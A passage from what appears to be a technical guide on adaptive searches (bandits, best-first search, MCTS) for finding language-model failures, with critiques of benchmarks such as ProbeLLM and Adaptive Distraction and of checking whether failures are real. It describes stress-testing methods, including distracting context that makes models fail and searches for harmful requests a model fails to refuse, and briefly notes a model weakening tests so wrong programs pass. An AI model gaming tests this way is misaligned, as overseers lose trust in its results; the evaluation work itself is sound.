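1. The search picks a basic request by Thompson sampling. This method keeps a range of plausible average rewards for each option, draws a random value from each range and picks the option with the highest draw. Options with few trials have wide ranges, so they still win sometimes.
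2. It picks how many skills to add, from none to three, and uses Thompson sampling again to choose ones that work together.
3. A language model or a template combines them into an item, and the target model answers it 14 times. If the pass rate is outside 30% to 70%, the item earns no reward and the search moves on.
4. Otherwise, the target model answers 26 more times. The search keeps the item if the pass rate is between 40% and 60%, or between 45% and 55% for instructions with constraints.
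5. The search updates its estimates, dividing the reward equally among the skills. If the item was too easy, it becomes more likely to add another skill in later rounds. If it was too hard, it becomes more likely to use fewer.

The search stops when it has 50 boundary items, after 1,000 rounds, or after 200 rounds without a new one.

Step 3 saves many attempts but loses some good items. An item with a true pass rate of exactly 50% still has an 18% chance of falling outside the accepted range after 14 attempts.

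Wang and colleagues ran the search on each of the nine reference models and then tested all nine on the new items. If the search worked, the scale should predict that the target model passes its own boundary items about half the time. In 29 of the 36 combinations of model and category, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%. Stronger models also got harder items, with a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.97 between a model's ability and the average difficulty of its items. The correlation was still 0.82 to 0.97 when the researchers ignored each model's answers to its own items.

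The largest exception was the DeepSeek model on harmful requests. The scale predicted that it would refuse 83% of its boundary items, but it refused them about half the time. The search had found requests that the other models handled well and DeepSeek didn't. Wang and colleagues treat this as a poor fit of the one-parameter model, but it may be the experiment's most useful result for someone looking for weak spots.

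The experiment doesn't show how much effort the search saves, because the researchers compared its items only with ones of medium difficulty for the reference models as a group. Average difficulty varied 20 to 55 times as much between the target models' sets as between repeated samples of the medium items. But each of those samples contained 50 items from the same narrow band of difficulty, so their averages were bound to be almost identical. To measure the saving, the researchers could have counted how many of the 500 random combinations were boundary items for each model and compared that with the number the search found for the same effort.

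### Testing new models

A new model first answers five items of varied difficulty, 40 times each. The test then picks the most informative item at the current estimate of the model's ability, and stops when the estimate has changed by less than 0.02 three times in a row. If the estimate is more than 0.5 outside the reference models' range on two consecutive checks, the search generates about 50 new boundary items. The reference models answer them too, which places the new items on the existing scale.

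Wang and colleagues tried this with five models from families that weren't among the reference models. The new model was outside the range in 7 of the 20 combinations of model and category, and they completed the extension for six of those seven. The table compares ability estimates from the items the adaptive test chose with estimates from the whole bank, before and after adding the new items.

| Model and category | Reference range | Adaptive, before | Whole bank, before | Adaptive, after | Whole bank, after |
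|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R 7B, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| Phi-4, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.80 | 2.26 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.01 | 1.79 |
| Falcon-H1R 7B, harmless requests | −1.27 to 0.81 | −1.81 | −2.20 | −2.34 | −2.22 |
| Falcon-H1R 7B, constraints | −1.25 to 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.99 | 1.76 |
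| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, pressure | −2.44 to 2.18 | 1.78 | 3.13 | 2.35 | 2.96 |

In five of the six cases, the new items bring the two estimates closer together. Some of this was inevitable, because both estimates now include the same items. For Phi-4, the estimates still differ by 0.54, although their standard errors are only 0.048 and 0.026. These standard errors assume that the item difficulties are exact and that the one-parameter model is correct. Asking the same question 40 times reduces the random error in its pass rate, but doesn't correct for the question being unusually hard for the model being tested.

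In the last row, the adaptive estimate of 1.78 is inside the reference range, so it wouldn't trigger the extension. The whole bank gives an estimate of 3.13, so a tester who ran only the adaptive test would underestimate the model.

The reference models also limit how far the difficulty scale can extend. A boundary item for Falcon on harmful requests has a difficulty of about 3.3. The strongest reference model has an ability of 1.05, so it should pass such an item about 10% of the time, or 4 times in 40 attempts. If the new model were five units above the strongest reference model, the reference model would pass the new model's boundary items less than 1% of the time. Forty attempts would probably produce no passes, leaving no way to place the item on the scale. All the models in these experiments were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so testing a current frontier model this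 way would probably require stronger reference models.

The extension is also expensive. Nine reference models answering 50 items 40 times each produce 18,000 answers, in addition to those from the search.

### Rewriting questions to change their difficulty

A tester can make easier and harder versions of existing questions instead of combining requests and skills. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *MorphoBench* with 1,307 questions from sources such as olympiads and earlier benchmarks. They added helpful or misleading hints at key steps of the reasoning. In 476 questions with images, they also obscured the details that a model had identified as essential. For puzzles about electrical circuits, they changed the number of terminals and used simulation software to work out the correct answer.

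The hints had the intended effect. This table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models:

| | Easier version | Original | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.2 | 45.3 | 37.7 |
| o3 | 48.2 | 45.5 | 35.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.7 | 34.7 | 32.3 |
| Claude 4 | 33.6 | 29.2 | 20.9 |

Obscuring details had a smaller effect. GPT-5's accuracy on the image questions fell from 49.0% to 43.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 36.8% to 35.9%, a drop well within the margin of error.

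Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more stable than o3, because it lost fewer points on the harder version (7.7 versus 9.7). But each score has a margin of error of about two to three points, so the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers obscured details instead, GPT-5 lost slightly more than o3.

MorphoBench is adaptive in a limited sense. Its developers adjusted the questions to suit models such as o3 and GPT-5, but every model, weak or strong, gets the same versions.

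A misleading hint may also change what a question measures. Wang and colleagues say that such a hint adds difficulty by increasing Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce the answer from the question. But a program needs only a few extra bits to ignore the hint, so this length barely increases. The model does worse because it fails to ignore the hint, so the version with the hint partly tests resistance to distraction.

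The circuit puzzles show that levels designed to be harder may not be harder for every model. Levels 1 to 10 correspond to the number of terminals. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 76% at level 1 to between 0% and 13% at the higher levels, below the 17% expected from guessing among six options. But o3 scored 48% at level 1 and 58% at level 8. Wang and colleagues suggest that o3's ability to use external tools may explain the difference.

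### Three sources of difficulty

| Source | Cost per item | Can it compare models? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from the generator or designer | Almost nothing | Only if the labels are right | May not match what models find hard |
| Measured pass rate | Several answers from the target model | Only on the same items | Imprecise with few attempts |
| Calibration on reference models | Up to 360 answers in Dynamic Boundary Evaluation | Yes, if one scale fits all the models | Fails for items far outside the reference models' range |

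PrismBench relies on difficulty labels, and the circuit puzzles show that this is risky. A tester can check the labels by trying only 20 items from each level on two or three models. If the pass rate doesn't fall as the level rises, the search shouldn't use the labels in its reward.

The measured pass rate is the most direct evidence of an item's difficulty for a single target model. For a boundary item, its standard error is 16 percentage points with 10 attempts and 8 points with 40. But the pass rate also depends on how the tester runs the model. In Dynamic Boundary Evaluation's tests of constrained instructions, 48.5% of Phi-4-reasoning-plus's answers reached the length limit, and the pass rate for those answers was 45 points lower than for the rest. Some items may therefore have looked hard only because the model reached the limit.

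Calibration puts items and models on the same scale, but the work grows with the number of items. To avoid this, *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* trains a model on items with known difficulties to predict the difficulty of new ones. This suits a search that keeps writing new items, though the predictions still need checking against real answers. The paper also provides difficulty values for existing questions in 22 datasets from HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework.

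The scale itself may fit the data poorly. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which the standard methods were designed. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation uses nine reference models, while human tests usually have many more test-takers. When Wang and colleagues hid a tenth of the reference results and predicted them with the one-parameter model, the typical error was 22 to 26 percentage points. More complex statistical models did worse in three of the four categories, probably because nine reference models provide too little data to fit them.

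A tester looking for one model's weak spots doesn't need to calibrate item difficulty. The generator's difficulty labels are good enough for choosing a starting level, and the tester can replace them with measured pass rates as results come in. Calibration is worth the effort when the tester wants to compare models that have answered different items.

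## Choosing between Monte Carlo tree search and simpler searches

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) passes each result up the tree and keeps returning to options with few results. Simpler searches drop one of these features. A flat bandit has no tree. Best-first search builds one but measures each node only once and always extends the most promising node. Whether a tester needs both features depends on how failures are spread over the items, how much the results vary by chance, and the resources each probe takes.

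### Best-first search in Adaptive Distraction

*Adaptive Distraction* (NeurIPS 2025) tests whether irrelevant context makes a model fail questions it can otherwise answer. The details below come from an earlier version, *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). One question asks where it never stops raining, and the correct option is that no such place exists. The altered version adds a sentence about a city known for overcast skies and another about frequent rain in the tropics.

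The search builds these versions step by step:

1. The generator gets the question and one wrong answer, and adds context that should draw the target model towards that answer. It does this for each wrong answer, so a question with four options has three children.
2. A classifier rejects versions whose meaning has changed. A length limit rejects those more than ten times as long as the original.
3. The target model answers each remaining version five times. The search saves any version that the model fails every time.
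4. The other versions join a queue. The search takes the one with the highest value and adds more context to it.

The value of a version is

$$V = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right) \cdot \text{depth}^{-\gamma}$$

where $r$ is the pass rate, and the researchers set $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. At depth 1, a pass rate of 0.5 gives a value of $e^4$, or about 55, and a pass rate of 0.25 gives $e^8$, or about 2,981. The second version would have to be about 55 levels deep before its value fell to that of the first. The depth discount therefore hardly matters, except among versions that the model nearly always passes. Pass rates of 1 and 0.8 give values of 7.4 and 12.2, and there one extra level is enough to reverse the order.

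In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini was both the generator and the target model. The search started from 300 questions in each of four multiple-choice datasets, and the researchers then gave the altered questions to seven models. The table shows the percentage of the original and altered questions that three of these models answered correctly.

| | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
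|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85.7 → 22.0 | 89.7 → 22.8 | 60.7 → 16.0 | 78.7 → 25.5 |
| GPT-4o | 89.0 → 27.7 | 95.0 → 37.5 | 75.7 → 49.4 | 87.0 → 55.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3 → 34.5 | 95.3 → 52.9 | 84.0 → 73.4 | 87.7 → 64.5 |

The paper's headline figure is a drop of about 45 percentage points, averaged over all seven models and four datasets. Human reviewers judged that the correct answer had stayed the same in 91% to 99% of the altered questions, depending on the dataset.

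Huang, Wang and colleagues also compared the tree search with three other ways of altering 100 questions. The seven models averaged 84.3% on the original questions. Their average was 77.4% after a single request for distracting context, 75.7% after padding that kept the questions' meaning, and 69.1% after DyVal2, an existing method for rewriting test questions. It was 32.3% after the tree search.

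This comparison is weak evidence of a tree's value, because the search tried many versions of each question and kept those that caused failures, while the baselines didn't select for failure. The single request made the models lose about 8% of their correct answers. If each new version had an independent 8% chance of causing a failure, 20 versions would cause at least one failure for 81% of the questions. Some questions are much harder to disrupt than others, so the real figure would be lower, but repetition alone could still explain a large part of the gap.

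A more informative test removed parts of the value formula. For 59% of questions, the search with the full formula found a version that the model always failed. The figure was 57% without the depth discount and 53% without the pass rate. A search that ignores the pass rate extends the shallowest versions first, so using the target model's answers to guide the search added only six points. Even with 300 questions per variant, the standard error of that difference would be about four points.

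The researchers also trained a classifier on earlier searches to skip starting questions that are hard to disrupt. Skipping them raised the success rate from 59% to 82% and cut the cost of each success by 22%, from $0.0082 to $0.0064. However, the search misses any weaknesses in the skipped questions.

### The argument against MCTS

Huang, Wang and colleagues don't use MCTS. The number of wrong answers determines the number of branches, so they see no need to balance exploring new branches against returning to good ones. They also say MCTS would add computation.

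Neither reason is convincing. Even with a fixed number of branches, the search still has to choose which one to probe next, whether there are three or thirty. Applying the UCB rule also takes very little computation compared with generating a single answer from a language model.

A better reason may be that the target model gives nearly the same answer every time, because their experiment sets its temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to 0.001. Most versions will therefore pass all five attempts or fail all five, so a second visit would add almost no information and the UCB bonus for seldom-tried options has no purpose. This may also be why the pass rate helped so little. If nearly every version in the queue has a pass rate of 1, the pass rate gives the formula almost no basis for ranking them.

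The trees were also shallow. About 85% of the successful versions for CommonsenseQA and 80% of those for OpenbookQA were within three levels of the original question. MMLU is a better candidate for a more careful search, because nearly 30% of its successes took five or more steps.

Best-first search can still get stuck on a near miss. Suppose a version and all the versions built from it have a pass rate of 0.2. The first version has a value of 22,026, and those at depth 10 still have a value of 2,203. An alternative at depth 1 with a pass rate of 0.4 has a value of only 148, so the search wouldn't try it until the first branch was about 149 levels deep. The method drops a branch if the model always passes the new versions, or if the lowest pass rate keeps rising from level to level, but neither happens here. Limiting the number of probes per branch would solve the problem.

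### A flat bandit over 3,000 topics

The internet search by Xu and colleagues treats its roughly 3,000 topics as a flat list, although they came from a tree. A language model produced them by splitting five broad categories (science, business, law, education and culture) into narrower and narrower subjects.

In the translation experiment, a probe fetches an English text on a topic, and three systems translate it into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian. Gemini 2.5 Pro rates the translations out of 100, and the text's difficulty is 100 minus the average rating. The researchers compared several rules for picking the next topic:

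- **Random search** picks any topic.
- **Greedy search** tries every topic once, then always picks the one with the highest average difficulty so far.
- **Epsilon-greedy search** picks an untested topic with probability $\epsilon = 0.7$, and otherwise the hardest topic so far.

Epsilon-greedy search also caps the number of texts per topic. The table shows the actual average difficulty of the ten topics each rule ranked hardest. The best possible score was 24.6.

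| Probes | Random | Greedy, on a tenth of the topics | Greedy, no cap | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 13.3 |
| 3,000 | 15.1 | 18.0 | 15.1 | 19.7 |
| 4,000 | 15.9 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 21.5 |
| 6,000 | 16.6 | 18.3 | 22.7 | 24.0 |

Greedy search does no better than random search for the first 3,000 probes, because it is still trying each topic once. By 4,000 probes it has overtaken epsilon-greedy search, but without a cap it then keeps returning to the same topic. Epsilon-greedy search is therefore most useful when there are too few probes to try every topic.

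Xu and colleagues didn't use the UCB rule because it has to try every option once before it can compare them. This matters little with ten options, but here it would take 3,000 probes.

The question-answering experiment covered 5,160 subject areas with 25 subtopics each, and measured how often Gemini failed without extended reasoning, with extended reasoning, and with web search. Epsilon-greedy search came close to the best possible result after testing about 13,000 of the roughly 130,000 subtopics.

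### Where the 6% and the hundredfold saving come from

Xu and colleagues report that their search explores only 6% of the space, and describe this as a hundredfold reduction in cost compared with exhaustive evaluation. The two figures come from different comparisons, since testing 6% of the space would be about a 17-fold reduction.

The 6% comes from the translation experiment. Testing 25 texts on each of 3,000 topics would take 75,000 probes, and epsilon-greedy search came close to the best result after 4,500, or 6% of the texts. By then it had tried practically every topic, because with $\epsilon = 0.7$ about 3,150 of those probes go to untested topics.

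The hundredfold saving is relative to random search. Epsilon-greedy search reached a difficulty of 19.7 with 20,000 requests ($104), while random search reached only 18.2 with two million ($10,403). The researchers estimated the results for the larger budgets by simulation. Two million requests would test each of the original 3,000 topics about 670 times, enough for even random search to find the hardest ones, so the simulated list must have been far longer. For a list of a few thousand topics, the 17-fold figure is the better guide, although it depends on counting 25 texts per topic as a full evaluation.

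### How failures are spread over the items

A tree helps only if a model that fails on one item tends to fail on related ones. Xu and colleagues tested this with a bandit that estimated a topic's difficulty partly from topics with similar keywords. The bandit did no better than epsilon-greedy search, and they concluded that similar topics may not be similarly difficult.

Their own results, however, suggest that hard topics cluster by subject. The five hardest translation topics they list are all legal: the difference between prison and jail, leasehold estates, reversions (a type of future interest in property), removal jurisdiction and victim impact statements. If hard topics were spread evenly over the five original categories, the chance of all five coming from the same one would be about 1 in 600. Keyword overlap would miss this pattern, because "leasehold estates" and "victim impact statements"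 have no words in common. A tree search could have found from a few dozen probes that law was difficult and concentrated on it, although nobody has measured how much that would save.

A tree can also be useful without MCTS. *TreeEval* (Li, Lan and Yang, 2024) uses one to compare two models. A language model writes a question on a topic, both models answer it, and a judge compares the answers. A tie leads to follow-up questions on subtopics taken from the answers, while a win for either model ends that line of questioning. The search finishes each level before going deeper, to a maximum depth of three.

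This took about 45 questions per comparison, and the resulting ranking of six models had a correlation of 0.83 with the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard's ranking. When Li, Lan and Yang followed each line of questions to the bottom before starting the next, the test took 149 questions and the correlation fell to 0.37. The correlations are imprecise because they cover only six models, but going deep too early clearly added about a hundred questions.

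The choice of search also depends on how common failures are. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a neighbouring field, AI agents that try to improve machine learning code. It ran six agents on 18 tasks, all with the same language model and 100 steps per run. The best tree search had an average improvement of 0.193 on a normalised scale, and a simple greedy search had 0.192. The agent that used MCTS came last. The agents had different prompts and memories, so the search method may not fully explain the results.

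Greedy search tended to do well on tasks where many small changes helped, and broader searches did better where few changes helped. The same probably applies to searching for a model's weak spots. Almost any adaptive search will have failures to build on if the target model fails 40% of new questions, but a greedy search may find none in its first hundred probes if the model fails only 1%.

The generator can also limit what any search achieves. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes a 2025 study of machine learning agents in which MCTS and evolutionary search helped only marginally, because the agents were limited by the operations they could use to change their code. Similarly, if a generator can only reword existing questions, a better search rule won't lead it to new subjects.

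### Noise in the results

Best-first search depends heavily on its first measurement of each node. Suppose the target model, run at a normal temperature, has a true pass rate of 0.6 on some version of a question. It has a 9% chance of answering correctly at most once in five attempts. With 20 such versions, the chance that at least one looks this hard is 84%. The search will then extend that version or save it as a success without ever checking the measurement.

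The translation experiment shows how large this effect can be. After 6,000 probes, the ten topics that random search ranked hardest had an estimated difficulty of 35.8 but an actual difficulty of 16.6. Most of them had only a few results, and they ranked so high largely by luck. For epsilon-greedy search, both figures were 24.0, probably because the search had used up all 25 texts on those topics, so both averages covered the same texts.

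MCTS and bandits correct for lucky results by returning to the same option. A best-first search can get much of this benefit if the tester repeats the test on the top candidate before extending it. Asking one question ten more times takes far fewer probes than building up averages for a whole tree.

Repetition doesn't correct a verifier that makes the same mistake every time. Xu and colleagues also guided their search with MetricX, another automatic measure of translation quality. Between 2,000 and 20,000 probes, difficulty rose from 17.3 to 20.1 according to MetricX but fell from 6.5 to 5.7 according to Gemini. The search was increasingly finding texts that MetricX scored badly rather than texts that were hard to translate. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, warns that even a perfect search algorithm will exploit errors in an untrustworthy reward. Testers should fix an unreliable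 verifier before trying a more powerful search.

### The cost of a probe

Repeating an old question often costs much less than finding a new one. Xu and colleagues' search cost $104, of which $87 went to fetching texts, $15 to scoring and $2 to translation. Translating and scoring the same text again would therefore cost about a sixth as much as a new probe. When new items cost much more than answers, it makes sense to measure each item well and then use a simple search.

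MCTS also needs a budget large enough to fill its tree. With three children per node and four levels, a tree has 120 nodes below the root. A budget of 100 probes can't visit each of them even once, so most of the averages that the UCB rule compares would be based on only one or two results.

Time can matter more than money. *AIRA_2* points out that tree search is impractical without parallel runs when one evaluation takes hours. If the items are agent tasks that take an hour each, 500 probes take three weeks in sequence but 25 hours in batches of 20. Epsilon-greedy search is easy to run in batches because some of its choices are random, and Xu and colleagues tested a version that picks several topics at once. The UCB rule would choose the same branch for all 20 places in a batch, because no new result arrives while the batch is being filled, so the designer has to make the choices differ.

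### Which search to use

A tester could begin with a flat bandit, record where each item belongs in the hierarchy of topics, and add tree search later if the failures turn out to cluster. The most successful agent in Zou and colleagues' experiments similarly started with greedy search and switched to exploring several branches when it stopped improving.

| | Flat bandit | Best-first search | MCTS |
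|---|---|---|---|
| **Use it to** | Find the hardest topics in a list | Find a version of a given question that the model fails | Find clusters of failures in a large hierarchy, or failures that take several steps to reach |
| **Structure** | Results on one option say little about the others | Each change builds on the last, and a lower pass rate means a failure is near | Results high in the tree predict results further down |
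| **Noise** | Moderate, if the budget allows repeated probes of the leading options | Low, or cheap to reduce by repeating the question | High, if the budget allows many visits to each branch |
| **Budget** | UCB rule: several probes per option. Epsilon-greedy: can start with less than one | A few dozen probes per question | Hundreds of probes or more, with quick results or parallel runs |
| **Main risk** | Missing a pattern that links several options | Pursuing a near miss or a lucky result | Spending the budget on averages that never become reliable |
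| **Example** | Xu and colleagues' topic search; Khairy and colleagues' reasoning demands | *Adaptive Distraction* | The aircraft collision tests; PrismBench |

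## Checking that the failures found are real

A search that rewards failure also selects for faulty items, such as ambiguous questions or questions with a wrong reference answer, so a tester has to check the failures before treating them as weaknesses in the model.

### How the search multiplies faults

Suppose a search applies the UCB rule to ten seed questions, with the constant set to $\sqrt{2}$. The target model fails 30% of the items built from nine of the seeds. The tenth seed's reference answer uses a wrong formula, and every item built from it inherits the mistake, so the model appears to fail them all. If the tester divided 100 probes equally among the seeds, 10 of the 37 failures would be false. The UCB rule gives the faulty seed about 40 of the 100 probes, so about 40 of the 58 failures are false.

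A flaw in the verifier can affect every item of the same kind, while a mistake in a reference answer may affect only one. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, as the HELM framework marks them. About 30 were invalid. Roughly 28 of those had a grading fault, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong reference answer. A search with the same marking rules could report a weakness in arithmetic when the target model had only phrased its answers in a way the rules didn't accept.

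*AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reverse problem in tree searches that write programs. If the search scores programs with a few simple tests, it builds on incorrect programs that pass them.

### How many failures could be false

Human checkers judged 93.6% of ProbeLLM's sampled reference answers correct, so the other 6.4% may be wrong. The table shows the possible effect if every model received the same share of faulty items and failed all of them.

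| Recorded failure rate | Share of failures due to faults | Failure rate on valid items |
|---|---|---|
| 86% (Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU) | 7% | 85% |
| 59% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 11% | 56% |
| 29% (GPT-5.2) | 22% | 24% |
| 10% (a hypothetical stronger model) | 64% | 4% |

As models improve, real failures become rarer but faulty items don't, so faults make up a growing share of what the search finds.

The estimate is too high if the target model sometimes makes the same mistake as the reference answer, because the verifier then records a pass. It's too low if the search has concentrated on faulty items, because the checkers sampled from all generated items, not just the failures. It also leaves out the questions that the checkers rated unanswerable (6.4%) or ambiguous (3.6%). If these faults and the wrong reference answers never overlapped, 16.4% of items would be faulty, enough to account for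 57% of GPT-5.2's failures.

### ProbeLLM's human evaluation

Huang and colleagues recruited four PhD students and one undergraduate, all in computer science, and gave them guidelines and practice examples. All five judged every sampled case.

| What the annotators judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Can the question be answered? | 93.6% yes |
| Is it unambiguous? | 96.4% yes |
| Is the reference answer correct? | 93.6% yes |
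| Did the judge model mark the target's answer correctly? | 100% yes |
| Which of five failures comes from a different cluster? | 93.3% right |
| Is the description of the failure mode faithful, specific and useful? | 4.27, 4.37 and 4.47 out of 5 |

These results are encouraging, but the evaluation's description doesn't give the number of cases. Even if the judge model had made no mistakes in 50 cases, its true error rate could be as high as 6%. The annotators also saw the evidence for each reference answer when they rated it, which makes a plausible mistake easier to accept. As computer science students, they may not notice an error in a question about spectroscopy.

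The score for correct reference answers has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If this is the spread among the five annotators, at least one must have rejected more than a fifth of the answers, while the other four rejected about 2% on average. Faulty reference answers could then explain less than a tenth of GPT-5.2's failures or most of them, depending on which annotators were right.

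The annotators did well at spotting the failure from a different cluster, compared with the 20% accuracy expected from guessing. But this tests whether the failures in a cluster resemble each other, not whether they are real, so a cluster of items that all had the same fault would also pass.

Audits of other benchmarks have found much higher fault rates than 6.4%. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran five copies of an auditing agent on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations with reference answers partly produced by language models. At least four of the five copies flagged 279 of the 1,047 items (26.6%) as suspicious. Typical faults were taking a wrong value from the patient's notes and adding up a score incorrectly.

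Human correction helps a great deal. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), annotators checked samples from Icelandic benchmarks. They judged less than 10% of the machine-translated MMLU questions valid, although that sample was small. A set written by a language model and then corrected by people was much better but still contained errors.

### What happens with a different generator

Huang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the weaker Llama 3.3 70B as generators. The table shows the average failure rates of three target models on MMLU, SuperGLUE, MBPP and TruthfulQA. The first row comes from the earlier experiments, on the assumption that GPT-5.2 wrote the items for its own test, as it did for the other two models.

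| Generator | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 44% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 31% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 56% | 56% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM works with different generators, and that stronger ones expose "richer and more severe failure modes". But Llama, the weakest of the three generators, produced the highest failure rates. It may have written harder questions or more faulty ones.

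If faulty items caused the whole difference between Claude's and Llama's results for DeepSeek, about a quarter of Llama's items would have to be faulty, beyond any faults in Claude's. The figure would be 36% for Gemini and 21% for GPT-5.2. These estimates differ too much for faulty items alone to explain the gap neatly.

The results for individual benchmarks make it more plausible that some of the generated items are faulty. When Llama replaced Claude as the generator, the average failure rate of the four target models in this experiment rose from 36% to 68% on MBPP's programming tasks but fell from 45% to 43% on SuperGLUE. A weaker generator is particularly likely to make mistakes when it has to work out what a program should do. The researchers could have settled the question by asking people to check an equal number of items from each generator.

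### Generators that favour their own model

A generator can also make a test too easy for itself. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this mainly in machine translation. A model scored too well when it translated texts it had written, and also when it marked its own translations. Together, the two effects led each model to rank itself first, even when the other models agreed on a different order. Instructions to write varied texts didn't solve the problem, because each model kept its own style. Making the texts measurably more diverse reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

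*Silencer* (2025) found several causes of this bias in models that write benchmarks, and concludes that reducing it takes several measures.

The generator comparison suggests that ProbeLLM may also have self-bias. GPT-5.2's failure rate is 15 points lower than Gemini's on items generated by GPT-5.2, but one point higher on items generated by Claude. However, GPT-5.2's failure rate is also 10 points lower on items generated by Llama, so self-bias can't be the only reason it does better than Gemini.

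The larger danger is a mistake that the generator and the target model share. If both give the same false answer, the verifier marks the target as correct, and the search moves away from a real weakness. A tester can reduce this risk by using generators from at least two model families other than the target's. Recording which generator wrote each item also helps, because a failure mode that appears with only one generator needs further checking.

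### When the target model writes its own tests

In PrismBench's experiments, the target model wrote both the program and its tests. Majdinasab and colleagues report that GPT-4o often wrote tests with the wrong expected output, so correct programs failed. Even a small error rate matters, because one wrong test is enough to fail a program. If a problem has 12 tests and each has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, 31% of correct programs will fail. GPT-4o needed the Problem Fixer about that often on the very easy problems.

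According to the paper's pseudocode, the Test Validator reviews the tests only if the program passes them on the first run, so a wrong test that fails a correct program stays unchecked during the repair attempts. The target model may then break the program to satisfy the test. The Problem Fixer can correct the tests later, but it can also weaken them so that a wrong program passes.

Tests that a model writes for its own program also hide failures. If a problem asks for a list in ascending order but the model writes both the program and the tests for descending order, the wrong program will pass.

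PrismBench lets the tester assign any model to any role, so a model other than the target could write the tests. The tester could then measure the target's test writing separately by running its tests on programs already known to be right or wrong.

### Checks during the search

**Tool-checked answers.** The generator should work out reference answers with Python or find them in a source. But a check that repeats the original method also repeats its mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks about applying written policies, found errors that appeared in both the code that produced the reference answers and the code that checked them. It's safer to have a second model solve the item without seeing the reference answer, and to keep the item only if the two answers agree. If each model were wrong 6.4% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both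 would be wrong on only 0.4% of items. But the check would also discard about 12% of items, which would tend to be the hard ones, so someone should look at a few of the discarded items before ruling them out.

For programming tasks, the tester can run the tests on a reference program written by another model before giving the problem to the target model. If that program fails, the program or the tests are wrong, and the item isn't ready. For tasks with tools, someone should complete the task once in the same environment. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, that its developers later confirmed. Some of these faults made tasks impossible, even though people had already reviewed the benchmark.

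The verifier should get only the question, the reference answer and the target's answer. If it is also told that the target has failed the last five items in a branch, it may be more likely to mark a doubtful answer wrong. Khairy and colleagues keep their evaluator blind in this way. The verifier should also be a different model from the generator. ProbeLLM's main experiments used GPT-5.2 for both, so the verifier was likely to miss the generator's mistakes.

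### Checks on the recorded failures

**Repeated sampling.** Asking the target model the same question several times separates lasting weaknesses from unlucky answers, but it doesn't remove faulty items. Suppose a search records 100 failures, with 22 from faulty items, 39 from boundary items and 39 from items the model always fails. If the tester asks each question five more times and keeps only those the model fails every time, about 40 real failures and all 22 false ones remain, so the false share rises from 22% to 35%.

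If the target keeps giving the same answer and strong models from other families agree with it, the reference answer may be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs* similarly gave a reviewing model the question, the reference answer and several models' responses. On GSM8K, 98% of the items it flagged as invalid really were, but this doesn't show how many invalid items it missed. Models also share misconceptions, so a tester shouldn't automatically delete items where they agree on an answer that differs from the reference.

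**Fresh variants.** For each important failure, a different generator can write new questions that need the same skill and work out new reference answers. If the model has a real weakness and fails 60% of such questions, it will fail at least three of five 68% of the time. If the original failure came from a fault in the test and the model normally fails 10% of questions at that level, this will happen less than 1% of the time. PrismBench also generates new problems in its third phase, but the same model writes the tests, so the same testing mistakes can recur.

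The variants need checking too. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) turned 100 maths problems into 4,473 test items by, for example, adding spelling mistakes or irrelevant sentences. If a variant was meant to keep the same answer, the original numbers had to stay the same, and for most types of change a model also had to confirm that the meaning hadn't changed. Golsefid also made some questions unanswerable on purpose, checked separately that they were, and counted a model as correct if it recognised this. All four target models did badly on questions with an impossible premise, usually calculating an answer anyway. If a question were impossible by accident, a model's answer could therefore look like an ordinary arithmetic mistake.

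**Human audit.** In the last step, people check a random sample of the failures. A sample of all items would contain few failures from a strong model, and picking the most striking failures would favour faulty items, because a wrong reference answer can make a good model's response look absurd. If reviewers find that 22 of 100 randomly chosen failures are false, the share of false failures overall is probably between 14% and 30%. GPT-5.2 had only about 115 failures in ProbeLLM's comparison of model generations, so a tester could check every one.

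Reviewers should know the subject and answer the question themselves before they see the reference answer. Including some items that the target passed keeps them from assuming that its answers are wrong, and can reveal wrong answers that the verifier accepted. An automated audit can help decide what to check first. The one in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* cost less than $15 for 50 complex tasks with five models, but its findings still needed expert review.

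When reviewers reject a failure, the tester should also check the item it came from and the other items built from the same source. In the example with ten seeds, finding the one wrong formula would let the tester remove all 40 false failures.

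## Measuring the gain over random and fixed sampling

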